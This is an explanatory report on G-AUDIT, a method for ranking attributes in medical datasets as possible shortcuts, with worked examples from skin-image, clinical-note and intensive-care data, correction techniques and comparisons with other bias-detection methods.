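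The gap would matter because researchers want to use the dataset to estimate how common stigmatizing language is, both overall and in different groups of patients. A model that finds less of it in pediatrics would make the problem look smaller for Black patients than it is. A hospital that ran this audit would need to compare the model's errors by race and sex even if neither attribute ranked highly.

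Drenkow and colleagues do not report a worst-case loss of AUC for any of the three tasks, so the notes audit provides a ranking but no estimate of how much performance could fall. Outside researchers can't calculate this themselves because the team cannot share the notes, which contain identifiable information. The skin images and the intensive-care records are publicly available.

### Intensive-care records

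The third audit uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients from a single hospital in Boston. The task is to predict death from information recorded in the first 24 hours. The inputs are those used in SAPS II, a standard score of how ill a patient is. They include age, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, laboratory results, ventilator use and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

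The 40 audited attributes cover ethnicity (11), insurance (5), treatments (12) and missing measurements (12). The preprint also calls them the dataset's 40 features, so it is unclear which of them the models received directly. Ventilator use, for example, is listed as both an input and an attribute. If a model receives an attribute as an input, high detectability is guaranteed, and the audit adds information only about utility.

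Drenkow and colleagues found that missing values made up a large proportion of the most detectable attributes. Treatments were also easy to detect, including ventilator use, intravenous fluids and drugs that support blood pressure, such as dopamine, norepinephrine and vasopressin.

The researchers compared the detectability scores from each of six kinds of surrogate with SPLIT scores from a trained FT-Transformer. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

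| Surrogate | Spearman's ρ with SPLIT |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.92 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.86 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 |

All six correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Before training a task model, an auditor can therefore get a fair idea of which attributes it will encode. Surprisingly, the surrogate with the same design as the task model was not the closest match to it.

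The lower correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. If both methods ranked all 24 treatment and missing-value attributes above all 16 ethnicity and insurance attributes, but ordered each group at random, Spearman's ρ would still average about 0.72. A value of 0.75 could therefore mean little more than that both methods separated the easy attributes from the hard ones. Values above 0.9 require much closer agreement.

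In the calibration, worst-case losses for an average task model were up to 0.2 AUC, assuming the shortcut is fully detectable. The preprint's introduction gives a higher estimated loss for flagged attributes, "often > 0.2".

### Shortcut or sign of severe illness?

Most doctors would agree that the width of an image file, an attribute in the skin audit, should not affect a diagnosis. The intensive-care attributes are harder to judge because many reflect how ill the patient is.

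Doctors give norepinephrine or vasopressin when a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, and such patients are more likely to die. A record of either drug also helps a model interpret other measurements, since a normal blood pressure means something different in a patient who needs a drug to maintain it. When a surrogate infers the drug from the patient's vital signs, it may be detecting shock, the condition the doctor was treating. An auditor should therefore expect a genuine sign of severity to have high utility and detectability.

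But whether a patient receives the drug also depends on a doctor's decision, and doctors differ in when they give it. If one hospital reserves vasopressin for patients who have not responded to other drugs, receiving it there indicates extreme danger. Patients on vasopressin will typically be less ill at a hospital that starts it earlier, so a model trained at the first hospital would overestimate their risk.

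Whether a test is missing depends even more on local habits. At a hypothetical hospital, doctors order a bilirubin test, which measures liver function, only for the half of their patients who worry them most. Of the tested patients, 20% die, compared with 5% of the others. A model that knows only whether the test is missing has an AUC of 0.67. At a second hospital with equally ill patients, everyone gets the test on arrival. The model now gives every patient a 20% risk of death, although only 12.5% die, and its AUC falls to 0.5 because testing no longer reflects doctors' judgment about who is most at risk.

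Different missing values can also be signs of opposite outcomes. A missing bilirubin result may mean that the patient seemed fairly well. Nurses measure temperature routinely, so a missing temperature may mean that the patient died or left the unit before anyone recorded it. If the patient died, a model could use the gap to "predict" a death that had already happened, which would raise its test score without helping any patient. Drenkow and colleagues do not say whether they excluded patients who died within the first 24 hours.

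Three of the 11 ethnicity attributes, "patient declined to answer", "unable to obtain" and "unknown/not specified", probably represent missing data too. Staff may be unable to obtain an answer because the patient is unconscious. An auditor who found high utility for "unable to obtain" should suspect severe illness before looking for an effect of ethnicity.

Medicare coverage could score high on both measures even if insurance had no effect on treatment. Medicare mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, and age is one of the model's inputs, so a surrogate can predict Medicare coverage fairly well from age alone. Older patients are also more likely to die in intensive care.

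The top-ranked attributes are therefore not all shortcuts. Treatments with a clear medical purpose are mostly real signs of severity, though their meaning can change between hospitals. Missing values deserve more suspicion because they reflect ordering habits and record-keeping as well as the patient's condition. An auditor cannot separate these influences with data from one hospital, because the hospital is the attribute that would help most and it never varies.

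### Did models use the attributes, and did they fail elsewhere?

None of the three audits shows that a model trained on the original data relied on a flagged attribute. The SPLIT results come closest, but SPLIT can recover an attribute from a model's features even when that attribute could not, on its own, have helped with the diagnosis. In the skin audit, it recovered skin color with an F1 of 0.632, although skin color had no utility for predicting malignancy. The higher SPLIT scores for year and image height could have arisen in the same way.

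The counterfactual tests measure reliance on planted markers. They show that a network will use an easy cue with a given utility, but not that a network trained on the unaltered images used the traces of their original size. Pavlak and colleagues also tested reliance with planted artifacts, then ranked the natural attributes of HAM10000 without testing whether task models used them.

Drenkow and colleagues write that domain experts confirmed the shortcut risks, but do not say who the experts were or how they reached their judgments. Experts can confirm that an attribute has no proper medical role, but they can't tell from a ranking whether a particular network uses it.

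The researchers also did not report testing any of the models at a new hospital. The intensive-care data come from one hospital and the notes from one health system, so testing those models elsewhere would have required new data. A test would have been easier with the skin data, since a team could train a model on some of the source collections and test it on another. The audit does not include this experiment, and the loss of 0.2 AUC remains an estimate for a constructed worst case.

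The best related evidence comes from Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, who trained skin-cancer models on 35,574 images from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC contests. Their training method discourages a network from encoding image size, which they used as a proxy for the instrument. If traces of the instrument were harming the models, removing them should improve accuracy on other data. They tried one version of the method with five network designs and five test sets, four of them from outside the ISIC archive or made with ordinary cameras.

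The AUC rose in 18 of the 25 comparisons. With the ResNeXt-101 network, it rose from 0.768 to 0.857 on Asan, a set of clinical photographs, but with ResNet-101 it fell on all five test sets. The overall pattern is consistent with image size marking a real shortcut. However, the training method may also have changed the networks in other ways, and the images were not the ones G-AUDIT ranked.

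## Deciding what to do about a flagged attribute

Before the team changes any data, someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or a medical signal. That person can ask whether the attribute would still predict the disease, and for the same reason, at the hospital that will use the model.

### Medical signal, stand-in or accident

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives an example of which correlations are acceptable in a dataset and which are not. The mix of diagnoses may reasonably vary with patients' age, but the mix of slide scanners should not.

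Age is a real risk factor for melanoma, but a dataset can exaggerate its effect. The auditor can check for this by comparing cancer rates across ages within each clinic. Suppose 60% of lesions at clinic 1 and 20% at clinic 2 are malignant, regardless of the patient's age. Age then predicts cancer in the combined dataset only because clinic 1's patients are older. If the cancer rate rises with age within both clinics, the signal is probably medical. A clinician should then compare the size of the rise with that seen in records of consecutive patients at the kind of clinic that will use the model. National cancer statistics are a poorer match because they count cancers per person, not per suspicious mole.

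This comparison matters because a model can rely too heavily even on an attribute that does cause the disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argue that when a demographic attribute directly causes disease, as sex does for breast cancer, a model's reliance on it should match the true causal effect. Race is harder to judge because it may affect disease indirectly, for instance through socioeconomic status, and that effect can vary between places and over time.

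If G-AUDIT flags the camera as an attribute, the clinician needs to know why each patient was photographed with a particular camera. If the clinics bought different cameras, the link between camera and cancer is an accident. If doctors at one clinic keep the better camera for worrying lesions, the camera is a proxy for their suspicion. Purchase records and the cancer rate for each camera within a single clinic would help to distinguish these explanations. The camera isn't a good basis for a diagnosis in either case. Even in the second, an AI model that repeats the doctor's suspicion adds nothing to it. Recognizing the camera may still be legitimate for other purposes, such as correcting for its colors.

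The best evidence for why a blood test is missing is a sample of patient charts. A clinician can sort the missing results by cause: the doctor saw no need for the test, the patient died first, or the laboratory lost the sample. A doctor's decision not to test is real information about the patient, but its meaning could change once doctors use the model to decide whom to test. The clinician should also check that the result was already missing at the time of day when the model would run.

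A valid medical sign can also become unreliable when it is recorded in a dataset. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) point out in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* that dermatologists properly consider a lesion's size, but photographers follow no common scale. A lesion may look large in a picture only because the camera was close.

### Collecting better-balanced data

If the team decides that an attribute is a shortcut, the most reliable response, and usually the most expensive, is to collect data in a way that breaks the attribute's link with the disease. The two clinics could each use both cameras and choose between them at random, so the camera would no longer indicate the clinic or the diagnosis.

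Adding images to an existing dataset is slow. In the earlier example, 300 of the 500 images from clinic 1 and 100 of the 500 from clinic 2 are malignant. To make both clinics' images 40% malignant, the team needs 250 more benign images from clinic 1 and 167 more malignant ones from clinic 2. At clinic 2's cancer rate, staff would have to photograph about 835 more lesions to find those 167. If clinic 1 has replaced its camera in the meantime, the 250 added images will all be benign and all come from the new camera, which creates another shortcut.

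Collecting more data is sometimes impossible. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, note that a condition may be too rare or expert labeling too expensive, so they add synthetic images of underrepresented groups and conditions. An auditor should run G-AUDIT on the enlarged dataset, because a generator trained on biased images may reproduce traces of the camera along with signs of the disease.

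A small amount of clean data can help keep a model from learning shortcuts. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a "teacher" network on a small, carefully balanced subset. They then trained a "student" on the full biased dataset, penalizing it whenever its predictions differed from the teacher's. Applying the penalty at several layers inside the network as well as at the output worked better than applying it at the output alone.

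On chest X-rays, skin images and synthetic brain scans, the student often performed about as well as a model trained on unbiased data, even on test data from elsewhere. The method doesn't require attribute labels for the full dataset, but someone still has to know which attributes to balance in the subset. The researchers planted the shortcuts in their training data, and natural ones may be harder to remove.

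### Reweighting or resampling

Reweighting needs no new images. The training program multiplies each image's error by a weight, so that underrepresented combinations of clinic and diagnosis count for more. To find the weight for each combination, the team takes the number of images it would have if clinic and diagnosis were unrelated and divides that by the number it actually has. Both clinics then have a weighted cancer rate of 40%, the same as the overall rate.

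| | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1, malignant | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Clinic 1, benign | 200 | 1.50 | 300 |
| Clinic 2, malignant | 100 | 2.00 | 200 |
| Clinic 2, benign | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

The weighted cancer rate is now 40% at both clinics, so the clinic's utility falls from 0.125 bits to zero. The pixels haven't changed, so a surrogate or a task model can identify the camera as easily as before. But on the weighted data, the camera alone no longer helps the task model predict cancer.

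The cost is a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of the same precision. The usual formula is

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is each image's weight. Here it gives 1,000² / 1,208, or about 828 images, a loss of 17%. For the malignant images alone, the effective size falls from 400 to 300. Throwing images away until both clinics reached 40% would be worse, leaving at most 583.

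Reweighting reduces the effective sample size much more when the shortcut is stronger. If clinic 1 had 390 malignant images and clinic 2 had only 10, each of those 10 would need a weight of 20. The effective sample size would be about 196, and those 10 images would carry half the total weight for malignant images. If clinic 2 had no malignant images, no set of weights could fix the problem.

Reweighting also distorts predicted probabilities. When a photograph gives no useful evidence, the model will now estimate a 40% chance of cancer, although the true rate at clinic 2 is 20%. AUC within a clinic would not reveal this error because the ranking of its patients can stay the same. The developer has to adjust the probabilities for each clinic separately.

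Grouping images by several attributes at once quickly makes the groups small. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) grouped images by diagnosis and by seven artifacts, including rulers, ink, hair and dark corners. Of the 256 possible groups, just over 90 contained any training images. They used GroupDRO, a method related to reweighting that concentrates on the group with the highest error instead of the average error. On a test set that reversed the links between artifacts and diagnosis, AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.68. When the training data were only slightly biased, GroupDRO scored below ordinary training, probably because the artifacts were still helpful in that test.

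### Cropping or masking the feature

A team can also remove the feature from the image, for example by cropping out a hospital's stamp. This works only if the feature has a clear location that doesn't overlap the disease. Rulers and hairs often lie across the lesion, and a camera's color and sharpness affect every pixel. Similarly, in a table, a team can replace the negative number that stands for a missing temperature with a typical value, though other measurements may still show that something is missing.

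Masking can also remove useful evidence. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, in both training and testing. AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on images from the same collection, and from 0.835 to 0.771 on images from a separate collection. The first drop could be the loss of a shortcut. The second is more worrying, because removing a shortcut should help on new data. The surrounding skin may have contained real evidence, or the two collections may share some shortcuts.

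The 2022 study masked only the test images and got a very different result. On the reversed test set, masking alone raised an ordinary model's AUC from 0.58 to more than 0.72, and masking combined with GroupDRO reached 0.74. The ordinary model had evidently learned real signs of melanoma, but visible artifacts outweighed them.

### Training the model to ignore the attribute

In adversarial training, one part of a network turns the image into internal features, a second part uses them to predict the diagnosis, and a third uses them to predict the attribute. The training program rewards the first part for helping the diagnosis and penalizes it for helping to identify the attribute. The quantity to minimize is

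diagnosis error − λ × attribute error,

where λ sets how strongly the program discourages traces of the attribute. Boland and colleagues warn that these competing goals can make training unstable, and that the method often needs attribute labels for the training data.

Hiding the attribute also conflicts with predicting the diagnosis when the two are linked. In the two-clinic data, someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess the clinic correctly 70% of the time by answering "clinic 1" for malignant lesions and "clinic 2" for benign ones. A network therefore can't remove all information about the clinic without removing some information about the diagnosis. Reweighting removes this conflict because it splits each diagnosis evenly between the clinics.

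That may be why combining the two methods works well. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several corrections on chest X-rays, retinal scans and handwritten digits. Besides adversarial training, they tested methods that divide a model's internal features into two sets, one for the diagnosis and one for the attribute, and penalize any statistical dependence between them. The best models combined this separation with oversampling, which repeats images from underrepresented groups. They outperformed oversampling alone while using a similar amount of computation.

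Earlier results for skin lesions were less encouraging. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to ignore the seven artifacts. Its AUC on a reversed test set rose from 0.447 to 0.514, still about the same as guessing. On a separate collection, its AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.760 for images taken through a dermatoscope (a skin microscope) and from 0.658 to 0.682 for ordinary clinical photographs. The largest reported gain, from 0.634 to 0.701 on the clinical photographs, came from comparing two different network designs, so the correction may not explain all of it.

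### Testing where the attribute and the label disagree

The easiest response is to leave the data unchanged and report the model's results separately for cases where the shortcut misleads. In the two-clinic data, these are the malignant lesions from clinic 2 and the benign ones from clinic 1. This doesn't improve the model, but it can stop a developer from releasing a bad one. The comparison of collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain was such a test.

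The 2020 skin study shows how badly a model can fail even when it does well on an ordinary test. The researchers strengthened the links between artifacts and diagnosis in the training data and reversed them in the test data. Their uncorrected models scored very highly in training and validation, but an Inception-v4 network scored only 0.526 on the reversed images.

The main weakness of this approach is that small groups give imprecise results. If the team sets aside a fifth of the two-clinic data for testing, the test set will contain only 20 malignant images from clinic 2. A model that finds 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Using cross-validation to test on all 100 of clinic 2's malignant images would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%.

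### Why corrections may not transfer

A correction that works on a reversed test set can still fail at another hospital. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues tested their models on four outside sets of skin images. GroupDRO helped consistently on one set, helped on another only when the training data were highly biased, and did not help on a third. Adding the masking step, which had produced the best result on the reversed test, gave a consistent advantage on only one of the four.

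The gains appeared mostly where the outside images had artifacts similar to those in the training set. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to ignore the listed artifacts, not to rely on medical evidence in general. This is a serious limitation for anyone acting on a G-AUDIT ranking, because the ranking also covers only listed attributes.

Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with corrections for unequal performance. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives, and measured the gap in error rates between demographic groups. The corrections worked on the original data. For example, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults in the share of cases missed, and some corrected models closed it with little loss of AUC.

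The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other sources. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, fairness on the original data correlated negatively with fairness on the new data, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Three more combinations showed only a weak positive correlation. Overall AUC transferred much more reliably, so a good AUC at a new hospital is little evidence that a fairness correction still works there.

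Their results also suggest choosing the model whose internal features contain the least information about the attribute. Across 42 outside comparisons, this led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. That finding supports running a test like SPLIT after a correction. Of the methods tested, adversarial training produced the smallest average gap.

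Newer correction methods have done better. The teacher-student results of Boland and colleagues held up on outside data in many cases. In December 2025, Harvard Medical School announced FAIR-Path, which reduced demographic bias in AI models that diagnose cancer from tissue samples. The Boston results are still a reason to recheck each of these corrections at every new hospital.

### Confirming a fix

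The first check is to repeat the audit, but the scores that should change depend on the correction.

| Correction | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced collection | Falls to about zero | May stay high |
| Reweighting | Falls to zero when weighted | Stays high |
| Masking | Unchanged | Should fall |
| Training to ignore the attribute | Unchanged | Unchanged |

After reweighting, the auditor has to use the weights when calculating utility, or the score will be the same as before. Detectability may even rise slightly. With the label held fixed, the clinic's highest possible detectability score goes from 0.88 bits to 1, because the diagnosis no longer helps predict the clinic. If the team repeated images instead of weighting them, all copies of an image must stay in the same fold.

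Training a model to ignore an attribute doesn't change the dataset, so running G-AUDIT again can't show whether the training worked. The team needs to examine the model, starting with SPLIT.

After every correction, the team should compare the original and corrected task models on the same test images. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* uses this approach for models that predict whether proteins interact, by changing the suspected source of bias, retraining the model, and checking whether performance changes as the hypothesis predicts. For a real attribute such as the clinic, the team can build the counterfactual test by selecting images so that clinic 2 has the higher cancer rate.

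A successful correction often lowers the ordinary test score. In the idealised model with 75% agreement between marker and diagnosis, the uncorrected classifier has an AUC of 0.93 on the ordinary test and 0.66 on the reversed one. A classifier that ignored the marker would score 0.90 on both. If both scores were 0.80 instead, the correction would have removed some real evidence of disease along with the shortcut.

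The last check is to test the model on data from a hospital that supplied no training data, preferably one with different equipment and practices. The team must not use these data to choose the model's settings. When Bissoto and colleagues deliberately used information from the test data to choose settings, the AUC reached 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the best result without it.

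## How G-AUDIT compares with other ways of finding bias

Most published methods for finding bias require a trained model, so a developer who is still collecting data cannot use them. A hospital that has bought a model can run it on its own patients but usually can't see the training data, so it can't audit that data with G-AUDIT. The choice of method depends first on whether the auditor has the training data or a trained model, and then on whether anyone has recorded the feature that might cause bias.

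### AEquity: which patients are harder to learn from

AEquity is the closest alternative for a team with data but no finished model. It compares groups of patients, such as Black and white patients, by how much data a model needs to learn from each. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues describe it in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published the tool in September 2025, according to Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*.

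The auditor starts with less than 10% of the data, taking equal numbers from each group. An existing network converts each patient's data into internal features, and the auditor trains an autoencoder to compress these features into fewer numbers and then rebuild them. The autoencoder's error falls as it trains on more patients, quickly at first and then slowly. The auditor fits a curve to the errors and uses its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, to estimate a sample size. The group's score, called AEq, is the base-2 logarithm of that estimate, so the estimate doubles with each one-point increase in the score. Gulamali and colleagues treat the score as a marker of difficulty, not a forecast of how many patients to recruit.

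The auditor also calculates a score for the groups combined. If combining them doesn't make learning harder, the researchers recommend collecting equal numbers from each. If it does, they recommend collecting mainly from the group that is harder to learn. A large difference between groups for one label but not for another suggests that the first label means different things in the two groups.

The clearest test of AEquity used a known case of a bad label. Some health systems used predicted costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Black patients had received less care, so those with high predicted costs were sicker than white patients with the same predictions. The cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups, so comparing accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. With total cost as the label,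 high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 in AEq, equivalent to a 39% difference in sample size. The difference was not distinguishable from zero when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

G-AUDIT could not have shown that cost was a poor measure of need, because it treats the recorded label as correct. It might have shown that race carried information about cost.

In the second test, the researchers used AEquity on 1,024 chest X-rays to decide which patients' images to add, up to a total of 30,000. The difference in AUC between Black and white patients fell by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings. These percentages alone don't show how large the difference was before or after the images were added.

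| Finding | AUC before (white, Black) | AUC after (white, Black) | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.61 | 29.0% |

For atelectasis, the model got better for Black patients. The largest percentage reduction was for cardiomegaly, where the gap was already tiny. For consolidation, the gap narrowed, but the model got worse for both groups. With a larger network, the widest gap, for pneumothorax, narrowed only from 0.074 to 0.070.

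The third test involved predicting deaths among 47,261 people in NHANES, a US health survey. Gulamali and colleagues report that choosing a different label and prioritizing data from Black participants cut the racial gap in AUC by up to 80%, or 0.08. However, the published scores do not support their explanation for this choice. They write that the combined score was higher than either group's, but they give 7.00 for both the combined data and white participants, and 6.6 for Black participants. Under their rule, those numbers would favor collecting more data from white participants. The reduction may still be real, but it is unclear how AEquity led to the choice that produced it.

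AEquity would probably also miss the shortcuts that G-AUDIT looks for. In the two-clinic example, 60% of lesions at one clinic and 20% at the other are malignant. If an auditor calculated AEq for each clinic and the photographs from both were equally easy to learn from, the scores would match, even though a model could use the camera to predict cancer. Conversely, AEquity could show that a model needs more images of darker skin, even though skin color had no utility in G-AUDIT's skin audit.

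### Testing a finished model on chosen groups

In subgroup testing, the auditor splits the test set by an attribute and measures the model's performance on each part. In the same two-clinic example, with equal numbers of photographs from each clinic, a model that recognized only the camera would have an AUC of 0.71 on the pooled test set. Within either clinic, every photograph would receive the same score, so the AUC would be 0.5. This drop would reveal that the model relied on the camera. G-AUDIT could flag the camera as a risk, but could not show that this model relied on it.

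*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) describes splits by patient demographics, scanner, imaging protocol, disease subtype and lesion size. The main weakness it identifies is that someone generally has to know beforehand which subgroups matter.

A good score can mislead even when it is measured on the right subgroup. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 people in the study. A routine fairness check would have shown no disadvantage for Black patients.

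The researchers then compared each Black patient in the test set with one or two white patients with similar characteristics. The AUC for these white patients was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the number of matches, so the gap shrank from about 0.07 to 0.05 or 0.04. The gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because the matched groups were smaller. Much of the original gap seems to have come from differences in the characteristics of the patients in each group.

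AUC rises when the patients in a group differ more from one another, because they are easier to rank. For example, a model that predicts every patient's risk exactly would have an AUC of 0.73 in a group where half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. If the risks were 15% and 25% instead, the average would still be 20%, but the AUC would be 0.58. Ladhania and colleagues found that the Black patients varied more in predicted risk, illness and neighborhood disadvantage. They suspect that unequal care and inconsistent records contributed, though matching cannot prove it.

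### Searching for groups automatically

An automated search reduces the need to guess which groups matter. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, called AFISP. Two of its authors, Adarsh Subbaswamy and Nicholas Petrick, later worked on G-AUDIT.

AFISP takes a trained model, a test dataset and a list of features. It estimates the model's expected error for each patient from those features, then selects the patients with the highest expected error. A second program looks for short descriptions of these patients, each using up to three features.

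The researchers tested AFISP on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate, using records of 60,998 admissions to five Johns Hopkins hospitals. They gave AFISP 91 features, including age, sex, hospital size, season of admission and more than 80 illnesses. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.919 for the worst 5% of admissions. From the worst 10% of admissions, AFISP identified 13 groups on which the model's AUC fell below the chosen standard of 0.944. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anemia and nonspecific lung disease.

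Nine of the 13 groups AFISP found involved more than one feature, so testing one feature at a time would have missed them. G-AUDIT has the same limitation because it scores attributes separately. An exhaustive search of 34,716 feature combinations found 748 poorly performing groups, including all 13 from AFISP. AFISP's shorter list is easier to act on, and AFISP produced it much faster.

The results show where a model does badly but not why. Several groups consist of very ill patients, such as those with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. Patients within such a group may have similar risks, which would lower the AUC even for a good model. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend further tests. When they added training records from patients with anemia and lung disease, the model improved for that group and overall.

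AFISP can also miss a shortcut that works throughout the test data. The five hospitals belong to one network, and if they share a practice that reveals which patients are in danger, the model can rely on it and make few errors for AFISP to find. G-AUDIT could flag that practice if someone had recorded it.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Even with automated searches, someone must decide which errors would matter to patients. The medical algorithmic audit, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a procedure for making that judgment. The audit team considers how the system could fail in its clinical task, identifies the components that might contribute to a failure, and works out the likely consequences. It then reviews individual errors, tests subgroups, and alters inputs to see whether the model fails.

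The great strength of error review is that a clinician can notice something missing from every record. A radiologist found the chest-drain shortcut this way. The clinician might also find that one kind of mistake is harmless while another delays treatment, which G-AUDIT scores cannot show.

Expert review of errors is limited because people can examine only so many cases and may miss patterns too faint to see. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe it as labor-intensive. Pavlak and colleagues add that such audits focus on one model at a time and do not measure how much of its bias came from the dataset. If a developer trains a new model on the same flawed images, reviewers have to repeat much of the work.

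### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. If the brightest area on a chest X-ray is a hospital's token in the corner, an auditor can discover the shortcut without the record of the token that G-AUDIT would need.

Heat maps work poorly for features that are spread across the image or overlap the disease. If the bright area covers a mole, the model may be using the mole's ragged edge, the color cast of one clinic's camera, or the distortion left by squeezing a rectangular photograph into a square. The heat map would look much the same in each case. Many heat map methods also need access to the model's internal calculations, which a hospital may not have.

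Other methods examine a model's internal features, as SPLIT does. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20 detectors, including some based on heat maps and some that test a concept the auditor defines with example images. Thirteen of them need only the internal features. The researchers used those 13 detectors to look for traces of sex, age and race in several networks given chest X-rays.

On CheXpert, between six and eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the network. Three of the 13 had given false alarms on synthetic data, and without them, only three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex. Within each network, the detectors that flagged age were the same ones that flagged race, which the researchers attribute to yes-or-no cutoffs hiding real differences. The number of detectors that agree therefore does not measure how strong a shortcut is.

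### Finding shortcuts that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it needs recorded attributes, and several methods reduce that need. *SHORTKIT-ML* describes two programs, GEORGE and Domino, that sort cases into clusters by a model's internal features and look for clusters where the model makes many errors. Such a program could separate X-rays with and without a chest drain even if nobody had labeled the drains. Someone would still have to work out what the images in each cluster have in common. Both programs also need a trained model.

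The 2026 study *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* examines the image signal itself. A clinician may find it harder to trace a pattern in that signal to a cause than to investigate a named camera.

A third approach is to create the missing records. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, cites work by Kim and colleagues, who used a model trained on images and text from the medical literature to check datasets for bias concept by concept. An auditor could use such a model to label every photograph that contains a ruler, then give those labels to G-AUDIT.

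When an attribute's labels are inferred from the images, its detectability score is usually circular. This matters less for a ruler, which is plainly visible, so the main question is whether it predicts the diagnosis. But the auditor should still check a sample of the labels by hand. If the labeling model mislabels the dark border of a melanoma as a ruler's edge, rulers will seem to predict cancer when they don't.

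*SHORTKIT-ML* is newer than G-AUDIT, but most of its tests require a recorded attribute such as sex or race. None of these approaches combines G-AUDIT's two scores with a search for attributes nobody has thought of.

### Was G-AUDIT the first of its kind?

Drenkow and colleagues call G-AUDIT "the first known method for fully quantitative measurement of dataset bias" covering both clinical and imaging factors. Whether that is true depends mostly on what counts as measuring bias in a dataset.

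Earlier researchers had developed both halves of the method separately. For example, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) compared several measures of association and recommended one based on mutual information. Such measures can show that the camera used predicts cancer, but not whether a model could identify the camera from the photograph. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed that race was detectable, since networks could predict it from patients' medical images. Their finding didn't establish whether race would help a model make a particular diagnosis.

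Some earlier quantitative methods also considered more than patient demographics but, unlike G-AUDIT, they require a task model. Pavlak and colleagues cite an analysis of skin-lesion networks that used mutual information to study age and sex alongside image hue and saturation. They consider another study the closest to their own because it tested conditional dependence to determine whether networks relied on particular attributes. AFISP, which also predates the name G-AUDIT, included hospital and admission details among its 91 features.

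The strongest challenge to G-AUDIT's claim to be first comes from the same team's earlier work. In 2023, Pavlak and colleagues presented their method as "a first technique" for quantitative screening of medical image datasets. It already measured utility and detectability, and ranked the image source and rulers alongside skin type. By the wording of G-AUDIT's claim, the 2023 method came first. G-AUDIT added support for text and tables, a way to handle data that precede the label, and calibration with a planted marker.

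G-AUDIT's scores are numbers, but people choose the attributes, set the bins and decide which high-scoring attributes are medically legitimate, so "fully quantitative" is also too strong a description of the audit as a whole.

Two later methods, AEquity and *SHORTKIT-ML*, do not rank attributes by both utility and detectability, so that combination remains G-AUDIT's real contribution. AEquity compares how difficult groups are to learn from and does not measure shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* comes closest to G-AUDIT mathematically. It looks for conditional mutual information between an attribute and a model's features with the label held fixed, much as Pavlak and colleagues did with a surrogate's predictions, but it starts from a trained network and does not score utility.

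### Independent use and public code

As of early December 2026, searches for G-AUDIT by name found no independent replication, hospital use or published criticism. This is weak evidence either way, because the journal paper was less than five months old and a company could use the method without announcing it. ICT&health quotes only members of the research team, who say they plan to expand the tool and expect it to work outside health care.

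The searches also found no public code repository for G-AUDIT. In the June 2025 preprint, Drenkow and colleagues promise to release the code needed to repeat the clinical-notes experiment on other datasets. Without that code, an outside team would have to write its own version and guess at details that can change the ranking, such as how to normalize the utility scores. AEquity and *SHORTKIT-ML* have public code, so they are easier to try and criticize.

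### Choosing a method

A developer could use G-AUDIT and AEquity while preparing the data, then run subgroup tests and an automated search on the trained model. A hospital with access only to a model's predictions could start with subgroup tests on its own patients' data.

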